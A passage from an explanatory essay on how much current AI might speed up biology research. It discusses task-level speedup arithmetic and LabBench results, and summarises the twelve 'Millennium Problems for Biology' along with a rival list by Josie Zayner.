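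The evidence so far reasonably supports the first but offers very little support for the last. Lauterbach's "impossible" is still too strong a claim to prove, but a forecast that required death rates to fall more than ten times as fast as they do now would need much better evidence than AI's success in mathematics.

### Which parts of biology would speed up?

A forecast for biology as a whole hides large differences between tasks. In *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, TsviBT (2026) therefore asks which tasks AI would make ten or 100 times faster and which it would speed up only a bit. TsviBT's examples of the second group include designing new kinds of experiments and understanding biological concepts.

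TsviBT assumes that AI stops improving dramatically, because of regulation or because progress stalls. This "current-shape" AI could still become faster, more reliable and more knowledgeable, and developers could train it on ordinary new material such as robotics simulations, but the term excludes AI built by substantially new methods. The essay is therefore useful for judging forecasts that rely on today's kind of AI, but not for predicting what a superintelligence could do.

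A project's overall speedup depends heavily on the tasks that AI speeds up least. Suppose a project's time is split equally between work that AI makes 100 times as fast and work that it makes 1.2 times as fast. The whole project then goes 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.5 ÷ 1.2), or about 2.4, times as fast. If AI made the slower half twice as fast instead of 1.2 times, the project would go about four times as fast.

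LabBench gives some support for putting experiment design in the slow group, since the models it tested were much worse at choosing experiments than at interpreting them. But a model that struggles with a task today may learn it with a few more months of training, as the mathematics forecasts showed.

### Twelve problems for biology

In September 2026 the company Edison Scientific and the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse published *The Millennium Problems for Biology*, which sets out twelve open problems and defines what would count as solving them. The list should make future forecasts easier to judge. Torres reports that Samuel Rodriques, who announced the list, called it "the last reasonable eval for AI in biology". Rodriques chose only problems whose answers a standard wet lab could check within days or weeks.

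The table shows six of the twelve, with the main conditions for success.

| Problem | What a solution must do |
|---|---|
| Origins of life | Produce cells from a plausible primordial soup without help. They must carry heritable information and multiply a millionfold, which takes about 20 doublings. |
| Freezing animals | Keep live adult mice frozen for at least 24 hours, then revive over 99% of them without permanent harm. |
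| Reading proteins back into DNA | Make an enzyme that turns a protein's sequence into DNA or RNA, and show that it works on at least 100 random sequences. |
| A better Rubisco | Improve the enzyme that plants use to capture carbon dioxide, matching the most selective natural version and the speed of the one in maize. |
| Regrowing limbs | Make adult mice regrow amputated limbs so well that observers can't tell which limb is new. |
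| Enzymes to order | Design enzymes that cut proteins at chosen places in living cells, succeeding at more than 80% of 20 sites. |

The last of these is close to what Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. Once the organisers name the 20 sites, the solver has 24 hours to produce the designs from reasoning and existing data, with no laboratory work before the final test. Regrowing a limb is very different, because finding a method would probably take years of experiments, even though checking it is quick.

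Another problem on the list is to design proteins that enter living cells and bind to chosen targets inside them, again with 24 hours for the design work and a required success rate of 80%. Claude's binders, some of them designed in 24-hour sessions, meet part of this requirement. But the laboratories tested them outside cells, and getting a protein into a living cell without damaging the cell is a large part of the problem.

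None of these problems involves curing a human disease, because a trial in patients takes far longer than a few weeks. An AI could therefore solve many of them and still leave Amodei's forecast in doubt. Even with checks this quick, the problems are harder to practise on than mathematics. If each check takes three weeks, a solver gets only about 17 rounds of feedback a year.

Three days after Rodriques announced the list, the biologist Josie Zayner published a rival one, *Josie's List of Bio Problems that need solving* (Zayner, 2026). She asks mostly for better tools, including cheaper ways to manufacture biological products, a supply of embryos for research and the ability to write very long stretches of DNA. She estimates that making the DNA of one mammal would cost around $1 billion at today's prices. She also wants a better stand-in for the human body than the mouse, complaining that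 "we have cured every disease in mice" and that most of those cures are irrelevant to people.
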